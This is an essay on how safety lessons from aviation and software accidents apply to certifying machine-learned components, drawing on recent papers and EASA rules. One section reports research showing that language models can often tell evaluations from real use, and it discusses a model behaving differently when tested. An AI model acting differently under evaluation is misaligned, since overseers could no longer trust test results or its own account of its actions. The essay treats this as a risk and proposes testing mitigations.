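Determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, does not separate ordinary software from AI, although people often say it does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning is a fixed function. It gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its mistakes are systematic. Chatbots vary their answers largely because their developers add a random choice among likely next words. Programmed software can also behave unpredictably. The Therac-25 at Tyler and the alarm software in Ohio failed only when events happened in a particular order at a particular moment.

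A neural network has no short description from which an engineer could predict its answer to a new input. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore treats the inputs as random. He defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong, so the figure depends on both the network and its surroundings.

Suppose a network misses 1 percent of signs in clear weather and 20 percent in snow (invented figures). It would miss about 1.4 percent of signs at an airport with snow on 2 percent of days, and about 6.7 percent at an airport with snow on 30 percent of days.

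### From a safety limit to a test set

Pai works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A network checks images from a camera on the aircraft for the sign.

1. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. After sharing out that limit among the parts of the system, engineers can allow the sign detector to miss a sign in one taxi operation out of 5,000.
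3. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a safe stop. The program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.
4. The detector therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses 10 percent of images, independently of one another, this happens about once in 20,000 approaches. At 12.4 percent, the detector just reaches its limit.
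5. To be 99.9 percent sure that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, testers need at least 26,393 independent images.

So a safety-related network that misses one image in ten can be good enough. But the calculation assumes that the twelve images are independent, even though they show the same sign within a few seconds. If low sun hid the sign in all twelve images on one approach in 1,000, that alone would exceed the limit five times over. The 26,393 frames in the test set also amount to far fewer independent samples, because they come from a handful of taxi runs.

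The minor rating is also weak because it depends on pilots continuing to look for signs, and a reliable warning may lead them to look less. Boeing's rating of MCAS failed because of a similar assumption about pilots.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson | Does it transfer? | What is different for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a malfunction by its worst credible effect (737 MAX) | Directly | Nothing, since the rating concerns the aircraft and not how engineers made the part |
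| Keep a safeguard outside the software (Therac-25) | Directly | The safeguard should not be a similar network |
| Make a monitor report its own failure (2003 blackout) | Directly | A network that still gives answers may have stopped giving good ones |
| State the operating conditions (Ariane 5) | With changes | A description of the data has to supplement the list of ranges |
| Compare redundant channels (Qantas 72) | With changes | Engineers have to measure how often different models make the same mistake |
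| Prepare people to take over (Air France 447) | With changes | People may lose skill while they are still doing the task themselves |
| Test under realistic conditions (Ariane 5) | With changes | Some models can tell a test from real use |
| Trace every function to a requirement and measure code coverage (DO-178C) | Only for the program that runs the network | Neither method examines the weights |
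| Rely on the record of an earlier version (Shuttle software) | No, after retraining | A small change to the data can alter behaviour anywhere |

### A correction table for a collision-avoidance network

Reviewers can't inspect a neural network's reasoning line by line, so an independent safeguard matters even more than it did on the Therac-25. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built one for collision avoidance at the German Aerospace Center.

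ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, picks its advice from huge tables that designers calculate in advance. Even heavily reduced tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A network can store an approximation in much less space, but it gives the wrong advice for some entries. The researchers dealt with these in four steps:

1. They trained a set of networks on every entry in the table.
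2. They ran the networks on every entry and compared the advice with the original.
3. They stored each entry that a network got wrong, with the right advice, in a correction table.
4. In use, the program looks in the correction table first and turns to the network only if it finds nothing there.

For left and right turns, the networks matched 99.65 percent of the entries, and the whole system took up less than 5 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they matched 97.77 percent, which left roughly 800,000 wrong entries out of 36 million. The correction table for these made up nearly all of that system's 223 megabytes. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a bigger correction table.

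This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the points in the table. Between those points, the program rounds to the nearest one, whereas the original system blends the values of neighbouring points. The tables are also simplified. The one for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers call their work a demonstration of the method, and estimate that each part of a full horizontal system would have roughly 20,000 times as many entries. An engineer who reused the small network at airliner speeds would repeat the Ariane 5 mistake.

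The method also needs a complete table of right answers, which doesn't exist for camera images. It corrects the network's departures from that table but not mistakes in the table itself. A monitor for the sign detector would have to use other information, such as a comparison of the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor rejects the network's answer. The sign detector can hand the job back to the pilots, but a network that steers the aircraft would need a simpler controller ready to take over.

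### When different models make the same mistakes

A developer who has no such monitor may ask several models the same question and accept the majority answer. This works only if their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models guessed at random among three wrong options, they would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

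The 60 percent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two of three models are wrong, they will often outvote the correct one, much as the two frozen sensors at Perpignan outvoted the working one. Buying models from several suppliers is therefore weaker protection than it seems, although Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that a vote can still be better than a single version. A check that works by a different method, such as a calculation or a database lookup, is more likely to fail on different questions.

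### Skill loss with AI assistance

Pilots lose practice because the autopilot does the flying. A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that skill can also fade when a person keeps doing the task and AI only assists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

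The difference is larger than chance would easily explain, but the study was observational and had no comparison group that never used the software, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain it. The result fits Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice people need when it fails. A hospital can check for itself by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking the detection rate, which costs little and keeps the doctors in practice.

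### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test results support approving a component only if it behaves in service as it did in the tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

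The study measured whether models could identify tests, not whether they then acted differently. But if a model does act differently, its test results don't represent its behaviour in service, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. Programmed software can do this too. Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that detected emissions tests, but engineers had written that rule and investigators could find it. The concern applies mainly to general-purpose models. A sign detector that sees one image at a time has little chance to behave differently in a test, though it may do well on test airports that resemble the ones in its training data. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from recorded real use and by checking a sample of the model's work after release.

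### Four routes to approval

| Route | What the applicant shows | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software assurance | Every requirement has code and a test | The program that runs the network, and some less critical functions | Behaviour that nobody specified |
| Learning assurance | The data represent the operating conditions, and the error rate is known within a margin | Narrow tasks with plentiful data | Very low failure rates |
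| Runtime monitor | A simpler part catches unsafe outputs | Tasks where a program can recognise a wrong answer | Tasks with no independent check or no safe fallback |
| Evidence from service | Enough hours without a failure | Moderate limits and unchanged versions | Components that change often |

Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary assurance methods can accommodate some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, up to level C, the level for software whose failure would be classed as major. They consider these methods insufficient above that level.

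Learning assurance began with a study by EASA and a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA turns this into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it learned. Applicants must show that the data cover the operating conditions, including rare cases, that the model stays stable when the input changes slightly, and that they can put a bound on its error with new inputs.

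That limit is the weak point because, according to Christensen and colleagues, EASA itself accepts that the theoretical limits are usually too loose for large networks. Direct testing doesn't rely on the theory, but showing that a network errs less than once in ten million cases takes about 30 million independent examples without a mistake. The correction table avoids this problem for collision avoidance because the researchers checked every entry.

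Evidence from service is attractive because it comes from real conditions. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours in a year without a failure, the record would support a failure rate below about 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is low enough for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one. If the developer retrained the network every three months, each version would have only a quarter of those hours. The network also needs to run without authority over the aircraft while the developer collects this evidence, so that a failure harms nobody.

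For a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the safety case should rest mainly on the monitor, because the monitor's reliability doesn't depend on predicting the network's behavior. Learning assurance can then show that the monitor won't have to intervene too often. For a pilot aid whose failure is rated minor, learning assurance may be enough by itself.

### The rules in autumn 2026

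EASA (2026) classifies AI in aviation by the role people play. Level 0 is automation that gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems act under human oversight. Level 3 systems need little or no human intervention while operating.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says they respond to the EU's AI Act and are meant to form a framework that can later be extended to other parts of aviation. AVweb reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

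The June 2026 concept paper adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. Both documents are still proposals, and the concept paper is guidance, so an applicant can use them to prepare but can't yet rely on them for approval.

A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, is writing AS6983, an industry standard for approving aviation products that contain machine learning. Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no detailed requirements. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. Makers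 will probably seek approval for narrow functions first, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

EASA asks applicants whether the role they expect humans to play is realistic in abnormal operations. Answering this honestly would have changed the rating of MCAS.

### Is aviation the right model?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers treat their technology as more exceptional than it is. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They say organisations keep failing to learn the same lessons. In their account, companies underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators.

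Their clearest AI example is a program that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Like the software that locked the thrust reversers on a wet runway, it did what its designers had asked for, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

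Large internet companies keep fast-changing services running partly through an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. If a service exceeds this budget, the company delays new features. Managers can override the rule, but they must explain why afterwards. An AI company could set a similar limit on harmful outputs or security breaches, although the limit would restrain only managers who had accepted it.

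Kroll and colleagues draw this evidence mostly from disasters, but Apollo was also rushed, and it landed six crews on the Moon. To show that rush causes accidents, researchers would need to compare rushed projects that failed with rushed projects that succeeded.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways to fail. Developers of general-purpose AI discover what a model can do only after training it, and they may have no agreed right answer to test it against. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice.

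Lee and colleagues exaggerate the contrast when they describe older systems as predictable, since Boeing quadrupled MCAS's authority late in development and race conditions are hard to predict. But they are right that a test result for one version of a chatbot, with one set of instructions, is weak evidence of how it will behave with a different version or different instructions.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues are mostly right about organisations, because a manager can suppress a warning about a network as easily as one about a valve. Lee and colleagues are mostly right about technical evidence, and they keep the safety case but change its contents. A sign detector with fixed weights and one task is close to an ordinary aircraft part, unlike a general-purpose assistant.

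For such an assistant, the lesson from the Therac-25 is still the most useful, if engineers apply it to the assistant's actions instead of its answers. Nobody can list everything an assistant might write, but a company can prevent it from deleting a database by giving it a read-only account. That safeguard works whatever the model does, as long as the model can't change its own permissions.

Audits also need to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, with four levels of assurance that depend on how much the auditors have to trust what the company tells them. According to the paper, current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Audit findings would state their assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. Ariane 5's reviewers needed such a rule, because the rocket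 reused software from Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory.

### Investigating a component that nobody programmed

Investigators can't find a faulty line in a neural network, but if its weights are fixed and the operator kept the inputs and the exact version, they can rerun it and see the same mistake. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the glare in an image, to find out what matters. By contrast, GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to reproduce the alarm failure in Ohio. Reproducing a mistake does not show which training examples led to it, however, and developers who retrain the network to remove the mistake have to repeat the other tests too.

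This depends on good records. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically store every version of the code, but developers often record their reasons for changing a requirement only in scattered notes. Without those reasons, investigators may blame only the person nearest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle in Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

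Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing scheme in which a serious incident at an AI company would trigger a new outside review, much as a crash triggers an inquiry. The auditors could see the company's private records and interview its staff. They would still have to treat a model's account of an incident with care, because its explanation of an action may not match what caused the action.
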